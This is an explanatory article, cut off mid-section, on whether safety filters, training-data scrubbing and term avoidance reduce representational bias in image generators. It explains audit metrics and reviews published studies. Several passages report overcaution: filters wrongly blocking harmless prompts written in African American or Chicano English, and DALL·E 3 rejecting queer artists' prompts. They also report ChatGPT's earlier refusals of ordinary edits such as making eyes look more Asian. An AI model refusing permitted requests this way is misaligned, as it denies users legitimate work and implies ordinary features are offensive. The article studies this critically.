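# Do safety classifiers, data scrubbing and term avoidance reduce representational bias in image generators?

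## What is representational bias in generated images, and how is it measured?

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request, or prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, DALL·E, Midjourney and the image tools inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and their pictures appear in advertisements, slides, news pages and lessons. When a prompt mentions a person without describing them ("a doctor", "a happy person"), the picture still shows someone with a particular face and skin. Researchers who collect many such pictures find that some groups appear far more often than others, or appear mostly in certain roles. Representational bias is a systematic skew in who appears in the pictures or in how they are shown.

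Three common interventions might reduce representational bias. Safety classifiers are models that predict whether a prompt or image breaks a content policy and block it if so. Data scrubbing means removing, reweighting or relabelling training images and captions before the generator learns from them. Term avoidance means leaving race, gender and other identity words out of the prompt, either by choice or because the system blocks them. Whether any of these works depends a good deal on what counts as bias and what baseline it is measured against.

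### Harm by depiction

The term "representational" comes from a wider debate about biased software, which distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocative harms withhold opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or services, from a group, while representational harms lie in how a system depicts the group. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, credit Barocas and colleagues with making this distinction in 2017. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, drew the same distinction that year in a keynote at Neural Information Processing Systems, a large machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo, she added that engineers mostly use "bias" in the narrower sense of an error in estimation or sampling, and talk less about how skewed systems affect different populations.

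An image generator that draws a hundred male surgeons may harm the people who see the pictures and the people missing from them, but it doesn't deny anyone a resource such as a loan.

Katzman and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, identified several types of representational harm in image tagging, where software attaches descriptive words to photographs. They define stereotyping as spreading an over-generalised belief about a group, which helps keep a social hierarchy in place. Demeaning treats a group's members as less worthy of respect. Erasure happens when a system fails to recognise a group, or the objects and activities that belong to its identity. Reifying presents the link between certain looks and a certain group as natural, rather than a product of history and culture. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image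 Captioning*, use a fifth type from the same taxonomy, which is putting people in a category without asking and so denying them the chance to identify themselves.

The list has to be read slightly differently for generators, since there is no photograph of a real person for the software to get wrong. Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, offer one way to do this by treating erasure as the extreme form of under-representation. For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a person" with SDXL, a version of the openly available Stable Diffusion. Their software labelled only 3% of the faces Asian, which is under-representation. Among 10,000 pictures of journalists it found no Asian faces, a clear case of erasure. Their data also contain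 stereotypes. The faces for "terrorist" were most often Middle Eastern and never White, and most of the faces for "criminal" and for "poor" were Black.

Sexualised images count as demeaning depiction. Ghosh and Caliskan documented such images of women from non-Western regions in Stable Diffusion's output, according to the review of earlier audits in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026).

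### Effects on viewers

Biased depictions matter more if pictures change people's beliefs. The most careful test of whether they do used image search rather than generated images. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) preregistered an experiment (filed its design publicly in advance) and recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. Each participant in one group looked up 22 occupations, drawn at random from a list of 54, on Google Images and uploaded a picture for each. A second group did the same on Google News but uploaded written descriptions. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then used a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male) to show which gender they associated with each occupation.

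The uploaded pictures were much more gendered than the uploaded texts, by 0.42 on a scale of strength from 0 to 1. The difference in people's beliefs was smaller. People who had searched for images gave ratings 0.06 more gendered than both the people who had read text and the control group, and those two groups differed by only 0.001. Some occupations shifted much more than average. For example, people who had read text rated "model" at −0.32, while people who had searched for images rated it at −0.62.

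Random assignment and a control group make other explanations for the difference unlikely, and participants found the pictures themselves, much as they would in ordinary life. But they gave their ratings in the same session, so the ratings don't show how long the shift lasts. The team also gave an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more bias on this test than the control group, including three days later, but the image and text groups did not differ significantly. Guilbeault and colleagues call this part of their results suggestive. A later study from the same line of work, which Dylan Walsh described for the University of California, found a similar effect on beliefs about age. People who had seen women in pictures of a job guessed a lower average age for it than the control group did, and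 people who had seen men guessed a higher one.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate headshots of financial managers, and 85% of the headshots showed White men. In each of 100 trials, participants looked at photographs of six real people, a man and a woman each from White, Asian and Black groups with similar ages and attractiveness, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated headshots, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and made another 100 choices. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that saw fractals instead of headshots, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

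AlDahoul and colleagues ran four simpler, preregistered survey experiments. People saw six generated faces and then estimated a percentage, such as how many accountants in the United States are men. Varied sets of faces moved estimates away from the stereotype in all four experiments, compared with the estimates of people who saw no faces. Uniform sets moved estimates towards the stereotype in three experiments, but not in the one that asked how many members of a profession are White. Presenting the pictures as AI-generated or as an artist's work made no detectable difference. People asked for the percentage of men moments after seeing six pictures of men may answer from the pictures, so this is better evidence about first impressions than about settled beliefs. Still, three teams with different designs found shifts in the same direction. The shifts are modest, and nobody has followed them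 for long.

### How a generator fills in what the prompt leaves open

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. OpenAI drew the pairs for DALL·E 3 from publicly available and licensed sources, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a very large collection from the open web. Both generators are diffusion models, which are trained roughly as follows. The software adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The software then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network has learned which visual features tend to go with which words. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by the prompt. OpenAI's newer generators work differently. The one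 it released in March 2025 is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece and bases each piece on those before it. Both designs depend on learned associations between words and visual features, which is what matters for bias.

Those associations include details that the captions leave out. The caption "a doctor examines a patient" doesn't mention gender, but the photograph shows a man or a woman. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that a sentence can omit a doctor's gender much more easily than a picture can. If most doctors in the training photographs are men, the network associates male features with the word "doctor", even if no caption mentions gender. A user who later types "a doctor" hasn't specified a gender, so the generator determines it the same way it determines the colour of the wall and the shape of the stethoscope, by sampling from the learned distribution P(picture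 | "a doctor").

A generator that reproduced its training mix exactly would turn 70% men among the photographs of doctors into about 70% men among the generated doctors. Real systems can exceed that share. Diffusion systems usually apply a setting called guidance, which pushes each picture closer to the prompt's typical content but reduces variety. Glickman and Sharot demonstrated a more general cause with a much simpler network, which sorts groups of faces into "more sad" and "more happy". Each answer was correct for half the groups, but 53% of the human judgements used to train the network were "more sad". The trained network classified 65% of the groups as "more sad". When they trained it on random labels with the same small lean, it classified every group that way. If the input contains no useful information, always choosing the more common answer produces the fewest errors. Similarly,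 an under-specified prompt, one that mentions a person but not the attribute being measured, such as gender, gives a generator no information about that attribute. The parallel is loose, since a generator samples and need not always choose the most common option, but it helps show how a small lean in the data can become a large one in the output.

The three measures act at different points along this path. Data scrubbing comes before training and is the only one that can change the associations the generator learns. Term avoidance changes only the prompt, so the generator's defaults still fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Safety classifiers act on the prompt, the finished picture, or both. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the chat model can refuse a request, classifiers can block a prompt before any image exists, and, after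 generation, more classifiers and a model trained to reason about the content policies can withhold the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes much the same layers, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the September 2026 release keeps their foundations. A developer can also use a classifier for data scrubbing, by running it over the training images to decide which to discard.

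Unlike term avoidance, prompt rewriting adds terms to the user's prompt. Before the generator receives the prompt, the system changes it without showing the user, for example by turning "a doctor" into "a female South Asian doctor".

### How an audit works

A safety classifier judges one prompt or one picture at a time, but a skew in who appears exists only across many pictures. A single picture of a male doctor, for example, isn't evidence of a skew. More generally, Wang and colleagues say that representational harms are theoretical constructs, so researchers can't measure them directly and have to work from properties they can observe.

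The auditor therefore begins with a list of under-specified prompts, such as "a doctor" or "a person", and runs each one many times, because a generator returns a different picture on every run. OpenAI used 20 runs per prompt in its 2025 evaluation, Balestri used 400 per prompt and model, and AlDahoul and colleagues used 10,000. More runs give a more precise estimate. If a generator really draws women in 30% of its pictures for a prompt, an auditor with 20 pictures can easily observe anything from 10% to 50%. With 400 pictures the range narrows to about 26% to 34%, and with 10,000 to about 29% to 31%.

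People or software then label each picture. Guilbeault and colleagues hired 6,392 people to label faces in search results, had three of them judge each face, and used the majority label. All three agreed on gender for 91% of the images. Most audits of generators use software. AlDahoul and colleagues' program finds the face, converts it into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises its features), and uses those numbers to assign a race and a gender. Both methods record perceived gender, race or skin tone. A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so there is no self-identified gender to compare the label with.

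What remains is arithmetic, and four quantities do most of the work.

The **share** is the percentage of pictures that fall in a category, for example 21% women. Everybody understands it, and it gives a direction.

**Normalised Shannon entropy** expresses how evenly the pictures spread over the categories. For k categories with shares p₁ to pₖ,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

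where an empty category contributes zero. The division by log k keeps the result between 0, when every picture falls in one category, and 1, when all categories have equal shares. With two categories, a 70/30 split gives 0.88, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 and a 95/5 split gives 0.29. The measure has no direction: 90% men and 90% women score the same.

The **frequency of heterogeneous outputs** is the proportion of prompts whose set of pictures contains more than one value of the attribute. OpenAI reports it alongside entropy. It is a lenient test, and it becomes more lenient as the set grows. In AlDahoul and colleagues' study, 4.85% of SDXL's pictures of doctors showed women. At that rate, a set of 20 pictures has a 63% chance of including at least one woman, and so of counting as heterogeneous, and a set of 100 is almost certain to include one. A model can therefore score high even when its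 pictures are heavily skewed towards one value.

**Amplification** is the gap between a group's share of the generated pictures and its share of a stated baseline, such as the workforce or the training data. If women make up 40% of a country's doctors and 5% of the generated ones, the generator has amplified the male skew by 35 percentage points. Some authors use a ratio instead, which makes the same gap look different (here women appear at an eighth of their real rate), so it helps to know which measure a study uses.

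These quantities can give conflicting results. For example, a generator might produce ten pictures for "a doctor", all of men, and ten for "a nurse", all of women.

| Pictures | Men | Women | Share of women | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| "a nurse" | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Both together | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1 |

An auditor who pools the twenty pictures finds perfect balance, even though stereotyping within each prompt is at its maximum. The entropy is zero for both prompts, and neither gave a heterogeneous set. Real results can be nearly as extreme. In AlDahoul and colleagues' data, women make up 4.85% of SDXL's doctors and 99.29% of its nurses. Together the two professions are 52% female, with an entropy of almost exactly 1, but the entropy is only 0.28 for doctors and 0.06 for nurses. Pooling can also hide differences between systems. Balestri's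 pictures from two commercial generators were 61.5% female overall, though one generator drew mostly women and the other mostly men.

Entropy therefore has to be calculated for each prompt separately, before any averaging. OpenAI appears to do this, since it reported an entropy of 0.27 for its 2025 generator. The generator drew 79% men across all prompts about individuals, so pooling the results would have given 0.74.

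### The baseline decides the verdict

Suppose a developer adds a filter to a generator, and the filtered system then shows Asian people (including South Asians) in 20% of its pictures of doctors. The figures below are invented, although the one for the world population is close to the real one.

| Baseline | Asian share in the baseline | What an auditor would conclude from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in one particular country | 10% | Over-represented by a factor of two |
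| World population | 60% | Under-represented by a factor of three |
| Equal shares among five categories | 20% | No skew |
| The same generator without the filter | 30% | The filter removed a third of them |

All four conclusions are correct because each answers a different question. Comparing images with the workforce shows whether they exaggerate an existing inequality, but it also builds that inequality into the standard, so a generator could pass while drawing almost no women in trades that employ almost none. Equal shares express an aim, which is debatable when the categories differ greatly in size. The world population suits a product with users everywhere, but it gives odd results for a prompt about a village in Norway.

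In real audits, the measured bias also depends on the baseline. Guilbeault and colleagues scored 685 occupations from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Google Images averaged 0.15, or about 57.5% men, and the US census figures averaged 0.08, or 54%. The pictures therefore lean male by 0.15 relative to equal shares, but by only 0.07 relative to the census. AlDahoul and colleagues compared SDXL with a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B. White people made up 63% of the faces in the sample and 47% of those SDXL generated for "a photo of a person". Men made up half of the sample and 65% of the generated faces. Relative to the training data, SDXL weakened the skew towards White people and created one towards men. White people still appear nearly three times as often as they would if the six racial categories had equal shares. The sample may not have the same make-up as the pictures from which the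 model learned the word "doctor", because the researchers kept only pictures that matched words such as "person", "woman" or "man" and contained a reasonably large face.

OpenAI declines to name a target. Its 2025 addendum says that the figures do not imply any single correct balance, and that OpenAI's choices may not match the population of any particular region. That position is defensible, but without a target, readers can tell only whether one model's images are more varied than another's.

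Testing whether a safeguard reduces bias requires comparing the same generator with and without it, as in the last row of the table. Residual bias, the bias that remains with the safeguard in place, can be large or small for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Anyone can make the comparison with an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Outside auditors of a commercial product see only the combined effect of the training data, the generator, any prompt rewriting and all the filters, and they usually cannot switch off one layer to see what changes. Developers can switch off individual layers, so their published ablations (tests with one component removed) are unusually valuable.

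### What the labels miss

All these figures reflect the errors of the people or software that labelled the pictures. Gender labels are nearly always binary. AlDahoul and colleagues' software and Balestri's both classify every face as male or female. Guilbeault and colleagues gave their human labellers a non-binary option, but the labellers used it only 2% of the time, and the team left those judgements out of its main analysis. An audit that counts every face as a man or a woman cannot detect the erasure of non-binary people.

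Software labels race less accurately than gender. On a standard collection of real photographs, AlDahoul and colleagues' program labelled gender correctly 94% of the time and race 73% of the time with seven categories, or 78% with six. The competing programs they tested matched it on gender, and the best of them came within a percentage point of it on race with seven categories. On images generated by SDXL, the program scored 100% on gender and 88% on race, but that test treated the word in the prompt as the correct answer, so it partly measures whether SDXL draws people according to the same visual conventions that the program relies on. Errors of this size distort the measured shares of small groups the most. If 30 of 1,000 faces belong to a rare group, a program that recognises 24 of them and wrongly adds 5% of the other faces will report the group's share as about 7% instead of 3%.

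The researchers' own results seem to include a case of this. They built a variant of SDXL that picks one of six races at random, with equal odds, before drawing each picture, so each race should make up about 16.7% of the pictures. For "doctor", the program counted 27.7% Middle Eastern faces and 5.7% Latinx faces. Together those make up about a third of the pictures, or two equal shares, which suggests that many faces meant to be Latinx were counted as Middle Eastern. The totals fit whether the generator drew them that way or the program misclassified them.

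A more awkward objection is that a program that assigns race from facial features treats race as something one can read off a face, which is what Katzman and colleagues mean by reifying. Auditors mostly accept this because they could not count at all otherwise.

Some researchers prefer to measure skin tone, which varies continuously and avoids racial categories. Two common scales are the Fitzpatrick scale, six types that dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sun, and the Monk scale, ten tones with better coverage of darker skin. But apparent skin tone in a photo, or in a generated image that imitates one, depends on lighting as well as pigment. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted the apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. He also noticed that generators tend to add blush to women's cheeks, which registers as darker skin.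 He uses the background of each picture to correct for the colour of the light, which helps with the lighting but not the blush.

Face labels also leave out everything around the face. A set of office scenes could be half female, with an entropy of 1, and still show every man speaking at the head of the table and every woman taking notes. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* documents a milder version. When only the word for the person's gender changes in a prompt, other parts of the picture change too, such as which musical instrument the person plays. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI*, a study of how generators depict video-game players, follows recent work in calling this "presentation bias", and keeps "representational bias" for who appears. The broader usage, which covers both, is more convenient here because a safeguard may well improve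 one without changing the other.

Researchers have begun to measure some of what demographic labels leave out. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 faces for each race and measured how similar the faces within each race were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which has a maximum of 1. Middle Eastern faces varied the least, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces varied the most. All the Middle Eastern men in the samples the researchers examined had beards. A generator could therefore produce the right proportion of Middle Eastern people while making them look nearly identical. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, moved further from demographic counting by writing a rubric of stereotypical cues, including cultural markers and Western beauty norms. They had the language model GPT-4o apply it to 1,200 pictures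 from three generators and score each picture on a Social Stereotype Index. Such an index can register costumes and backdrops that face labels miss, but it depends on what GPT-4o classifies as a stereotype, and GPT-4o was trained on much of the same internet data as the generators.

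## Do safety classifiers reduce representational bias?

Developers built safety filters mainly to keep out pornography, gore and hate symbols, not to balance who appears in images. The filters still affect representation. They remove demeaning depictions when they block sexualised pictures of women, but they also make women rarer if they block harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men.

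### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which blocks any prompt that contains a listed word or phrase. The keyword filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing such safeguards, has 20 terms for bloody content, 202 for political figures and 440 for logos. Blocklists are predictable and take little compute, but they match words regardless of context. If a list included "lesbian" because the word is common in pornographic captions, the system would also refuse "a lesbian couple at their wedding".

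A prompt classifier is a neural network trained on prompts labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It converts the whole prompt into an embedding and computes a score from it, often the probability that the prompt is unsafe. The system blocks the prompt if the score passes a threshold, such as 0.5. Lowering the threshold blocks more unsafe prompts (a higher true positive rate) but also more harmless ones (a higher false positive rate).

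A harmless prompt can still lead to an unacceptable picture, so many systems also check the output. Image classifiers often start from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with their captions. One network turns pictures into embeddings and the other does the same for text. Training moved the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together, so a picture's embedding reflects much of what a caption would mention.

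Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker uses these embeddings directly. As Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, explain, it measures the cosine similarity between a generated picture and a set of predefined unsafe concepts. For a picture x with embedding e(x), concepts c₁ to cₙ and thresholds t₁ to tₙ, the checker flags x if

cos(e(x), cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i.

The checker is separate from the generator and plays no part in its training.

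For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built a more elaborate classifier to catch nudity and sexual content, which it calls "racy". The engineers left the CLIP image encoder unchanged and trained only a small scoring model on top of it. At first they labelled each picture according to whether moderation software had flagged its prompt, but some flagged prompts produced safe pictures. So they relabelled the collection using confidence scores from a Microsoft image-rating service, after checking 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a threshold.

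The classifier had particular trouble with pictures in which only a small area was offensive. The engineers pasted parts of racy pictures over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. They also pasted harmless parts in the same way, so that the model couldn't simply learn to spot pasting. On a test set of 64 hard cases, many of this kind, the baseline classifier caught one picture, and the final version, which also examined three crops of each picture, caught 50. On another test set, the share of acceptable pictures wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. These rates pool pictures of men and women, so they don't show how the remaining errors are divided between the two groups.

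### What they prevent

Early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced unrequested racy pictures. A prompt describing "an individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park" could do this. OpenAI saw the problem across genders but found it most pronounced in pictures of women, which makes it relevant to representational bias.

DALL·E 3 used classifier guidance rather than simply blocking racy pictures, so that a harmless request, such as one for a picnic, would still produce a picture. When the output classifier flagged a picture, the system submitted the prompt again with a special marker, and this time the classifier took part in the denoising. At each step, the software worked out which small changes to the unfinished picture would lower the classifier's score, and pushed the picture in that direction.

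The launch version of DALL·E 3 produced unrequested racy pictures 0.7% of the time on prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI says the rate fell to this level but doesn't give the earlier rate. The launch version also had several other safeguards, so it is unclear how much guidance alone contributed. The figure dates from October 2023, before OpenAI switched to an autoregressive generator.

Filters also target hateful imagery, but there is less evidence that they catch it. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open project to find harmful outputs of image generators, compared image classifiers with human judgements. Among the pictures that people had judged unsafe, the classifiers caught 99.5% of the sexual ones, 58.8% of the violent ones, 3 of 10 in the hate category and 4 of 17 in the bias category. The hate and bias samples are very small, but the ranking fits the tools' purpose. The paper describes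 the Safety Checker as focused mainly on sexually explicit content and likely to miss harmful stereotyping.

### A skew has no single offending picture

Much representational bias appears only across many images, unlike the bias in those 17 pictures, which people could object to individually. Balestri's 2026 audit of two commercial generators classed as white more than 96% of the people they drew for prompts such as "a person". None of those portraits breaks a content policy by itself, so a classifier that judges them one at a time would miss the imbalance.

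The same limit applies to how people appear. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked four open generators for "a realistic photograph" of a man working in a given occupation, and then of a woman working in the same one. Each pair started from the same random noise, so only the gender word differed. A vision-language model, which can write text about pictures, described every picture without mentioning gender, and the researchers compared the descriptions within pairs. Men tended to be doing the job, while women tended to be posing for the camera. This difference appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it was wider in occupations that employ few women.

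Pictures of an engineer smiling at the camera and an engineer at a machine are each unobjectionable, and the bias lies in the difference between them. The researchers also found that the layout responsible for this bias forms in the first few denoising steps, long before there is a picture for an output classifier to check. Their remedy works inside the generator, which follows the average of the predictions for "man" and "woman" during the early steps and then switches to the gender the user requested. This removed 79–97% of the difference in pose, activity and framing, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender.

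A generator can produce fewer pictures that a safety classifier flags while its gender skew grows. Wu and colleagues ran 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures through three successive versions of Stable Diffusion, with ten pictures per prompt. The Safety Checker flagged an average of 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL. The researchers also tested ten occupations with prompts that didn't specify gender. Two of the ten produced people of only one gender in version 1.5, and eight did in SDXL. The models changed between versions and the researchers used the checker only to measure their output, so this isn't evidence that blocking causes skew.

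### What blocking does to the shares

Suppose a generator given the prompt "a surgeon" produces 90 pictures of men and 10 of women, and a developer wants equal numbers but can only block pictures. The filter would have to discard 80 acceptable pictures of men, leaving 10 of men and 10 of women. At that rate, delivering 100 balanced pictures would require generating 500.

Blocking only pictures of men can produce parity if the generator produces some pictures of women. If women make up a share w of the pictures, and w is below one half, the filter must discard a fraction (1 − 2w)/(1 − w) of the pictures of men, which leaves a fraction 2w of the original set. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 4.85% of SDXL's doctors were women. At that share, the filter would have to discard about 95% of the pictures of men, and fewer than one in ten of all the pictures would remain.

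A filter could balance the images for "a surgeon" without keeping count, by randomly rejecting eight of every nine that show men. But a content policy doesn't contain the information needed to set that rate. Someone would first have to measure the skew for that prompt, then do the same for "a nurse", where the skew runs the other way.

Ordinary safety filters block for other reasons, and their effect on representation depends on whether they block some groups more than others. Let f be the fraction of women's pictures that a filter blocks and m the fraction of men's. The share of women among the pictures that users receive is then

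w′ = w(1 − f) / [w(1 − f) + (1 − w)(1 − m)].

If a filter removes 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men from a balanced set of 100, 45 pictures of women and 49 of men remain, and the share of women falls to 47.9%. The formula also holds when the system retries after every block, provided that each attempt uses the same generator, settings and filter.

The table applies the formula to a few invented cases.

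| Women before filtering | Women's pictures blocked | Men's pictures blocked | Women after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 0% | 88.9% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% | 47.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 2% | 33.8% |

If a safety classifier blocks a fraction f of the pictures of women and a fraction m of the pictures of men, the ratio of women to men is multiplied by (1 − f)/(1 − m). Even a strict filter therefore leaves the skew unchanged if it blocks both groups at the same rate. A filter that rarely blocks anything can't shift the shares much either. For example, blocking 1% of the pictures of women and none of the pictures of men lowers the share of women in a balanced set from 50% to 49.7%.

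### Whose pictures get blocked

Few researchers have measured f and m for an image generator. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) came close in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*. They started with 4,614 web photographs of people, which human annotators had labelled by perceived gender, age, skin tone and ethnicity. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one picture from each photograph's caption, then ran the Safety Checker on the results. It flagged 36 pictures. Captions from photographs showing only women made up 35.04% of all captions but accounted for 51.61% of the flags.

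That looks like unequal blocking, but a count of 36 is very small. The percentages don't quite fit that count either, because 51.61% is 16 out of 31 and no whole number out of 36 gives that figure. If 31 is the right base, chance alone would produce 16 or more women about 4% of the time, and the team compared four attributes, including gender. The share of captions from photographs of only White people rose by nearly as much, from 48% of the captions to 65% of the flags, and the researchers did not consider that difference prominent.

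Garcia and colleagues also acknowledge that their design doesn't establish the cause. Stable Diffusion may draw more sexualised pictures when a caption describes a woman, in which case the checker is working as intended. Or the checker may be more likely to flag women's bodies in equally innocent pictures. People could distinguish between these explanations by judging every flagged picture, but at this flagging rate, a test with 1,000 flags would need about 128,000 pictures. Either way, the effect on who appears was tiny. Removing 31 pictures, 16 of them from women's captions, lowers the share of women's captions from 35.04% to 34.93%.

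Averages like this can hide much larger effects on particular subjects, because blocks cluster around certain words and themes. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL·E 3 for five weeks and logged their prompts. The system rejected 401 of the 2,092 prompts. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each word was associated with rejection. The words "lgbtqia", "multigender" and "female" were among the 40 most strongly associated with rejection, and "male" was among the 40 most strongly associated with acceptance.

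"Robot" and "banana" were also among the words tied to rejection, so no single word should be given much weight. Several artists were deliberately testing the system's limits, and 325 repeated prompts account for 1,499 of the attempts, so one person's repeated attempts could explain a word's link to rejection. Taylor and colleagues present the regression as support for what the artists reported, not as a comprehensive audit. One artist said that adding women to almost any scene brought more resistance from the filter. Another tried the single word "intimacy" 24 times. DALL·E 3 refused five times, and none of the images it produced showed a same-sex couple. Nobody outside the system can tell whether any of the five refused images would have shown one, or whether the generator never produced any.

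The largest gender gap comes from text. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (Balestri, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4o with requests on sexual and violent themes, submitting each one 30 times. ChatGPT-4o answered 55.83% of the requests that specified a man and 6.67% of those that specified a woman. For instance, it answered a request about killing a man 24 of 30 times, but never answered the same request about a woman. Because the requests were sexual or violent, the gap could reflect extra protection for women as easily as suppression of content about them, and it doesn't show that the system refuses ordinary depictions of women.

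The gap did not appear in images either. Balestri started with a scene of a nuclear disaster and asked ChatGPT-4o to add to it, making up to ten attempts at each addition. It added corpses and blood but refused partial nudity for both men and women. In his 2026 audit, he writes that this earlier work found similar asymmetries in image generation, but the test doesn't support that claim for gender.

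### Whose words get blocked

A much larger experiment on prompt filters provides better evidence of unequal treatment by ethnicity. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless picture captions from Standard American English into five other dialects, then ran every version through three filters. The open-source classifier NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.58% of the standard prompts, 32.37% of those in African American English and 43.75% of those in Chicano English. One caption, describing a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, scored 0.07 in the standard version and 0.69 in African American English.

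The classifier was responding to something in the dialects themselves, not to unfamiliar spelling. When the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until their embeddings had moved as far as the dialect versions had, the rate of false flags changed by less than half a percentage point. However, the classifier's rate of false flags was the same for Indian English as for standard prompts, and lower for Jamaican English. OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial filter, wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any variety of English.

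A model wrote the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them, so the exact rates may not hold for real users. The experiment also concerns who can get a picture rather than who appears in it. But blocking requests can affect who appears when people use their own dialect to ask for pictures of their own lives. A filter that scores everyday speech as obscene is also demeaning in itself.

The cause seems to be a lack of dialect examples in the training data. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier of the same type only on Standard American English, its false positive rate on the other dialects differed from its rate on Standard American English by 11.5 percentage points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties eliminated the difference, and even 1% of dialect examples kept it below 0.2 points.

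Refusals can also imply that there is something wrong with a person's features. When ChatGPT gained a new image generator in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained why the company had changed its rules. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) wrote that the model had previously refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" or "make this person heavier". She acknowledged that these refusals had been "unintentionally implying these attributes were inherently offensive".

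Such a refusal affects representation even if it hardly changes the number of Asian faces in circulation, because it puts an ordinary feature of many people's faces in the same category as gore. The old rule had a rationale, since people can use such edits to mock someone. Jang responded that staff should ask whether their discomfort came from personal preference or from a real prospect of harm. OpenAI moved from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to narrower ones, a relaxation that Willison (2025) called notable on his blog that week. Jang acknowledges the old policy but gives no figures on how often it led to refusals.

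### The case for the filters

These filters can fairly be judged by the harms they target, since nobody designed them to balance the demographics of surgeons in generated pictures. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) gave harmful prompts to ten popular Stable Diffusion models and found no refusals or other safety measures. The models produced sexual and violent pictures, and Black people appeared disproportionately often in the violent ones. A filter that stops such pictures also removes some racist depictions.

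This reply justifies having filters, but not false alarms that fall on particular groups, and developers can reduce those false alarms without letting harmful pictures through. Training on more varied examples removed the dialect gap in Kim and colleagues' retrained classifier. Steering a picture away from unsafe content can also distort harmless pictures less than altering the text that guides the generator. Kim and colleagues tested one safeguard of each kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using harmless prompts. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the encoded prompt, pulled the picture well away from the requested scene for about 20% of standard prompts and 50% of those in Chicano English. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the denoising, did so for 1% or less of either. The measure is coarse because it counts any drop in the match between picture and text, including a change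 of style, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an artefact.

None of these improvements changes what a generator draws for "a surgeon". OpenAI treated that problem separately, changing how ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts after the people in early DALL·E 3 images turned out to be mostly white, young and female.

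## What does removing unsafe training images do to bias?

Removing unsafe pictures before training changes what the generator learns, unlike filtering prompts or finished pictures. It can therefore also change who appears when a user asks for "a surgeon". In the best-documented case, removing them made women appear less often in the generated pictures.

### The DALL·E 2 experiment

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. In a post about preparing that data, OpenAI described how it removed violent and sexual pictures. For each category, engineers wrote a specification, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples and trained a classifier, which they then improved in rounds. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To reduce misses, the engineers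 trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which unsafe examples these versions tended to get wrong and had people label similar pictures from the main collection.

OpenAI set the final classifiers to remove too much rather than too little. It reasoned that engineers can teach a model something new later much more easily than they can make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate the content policy.

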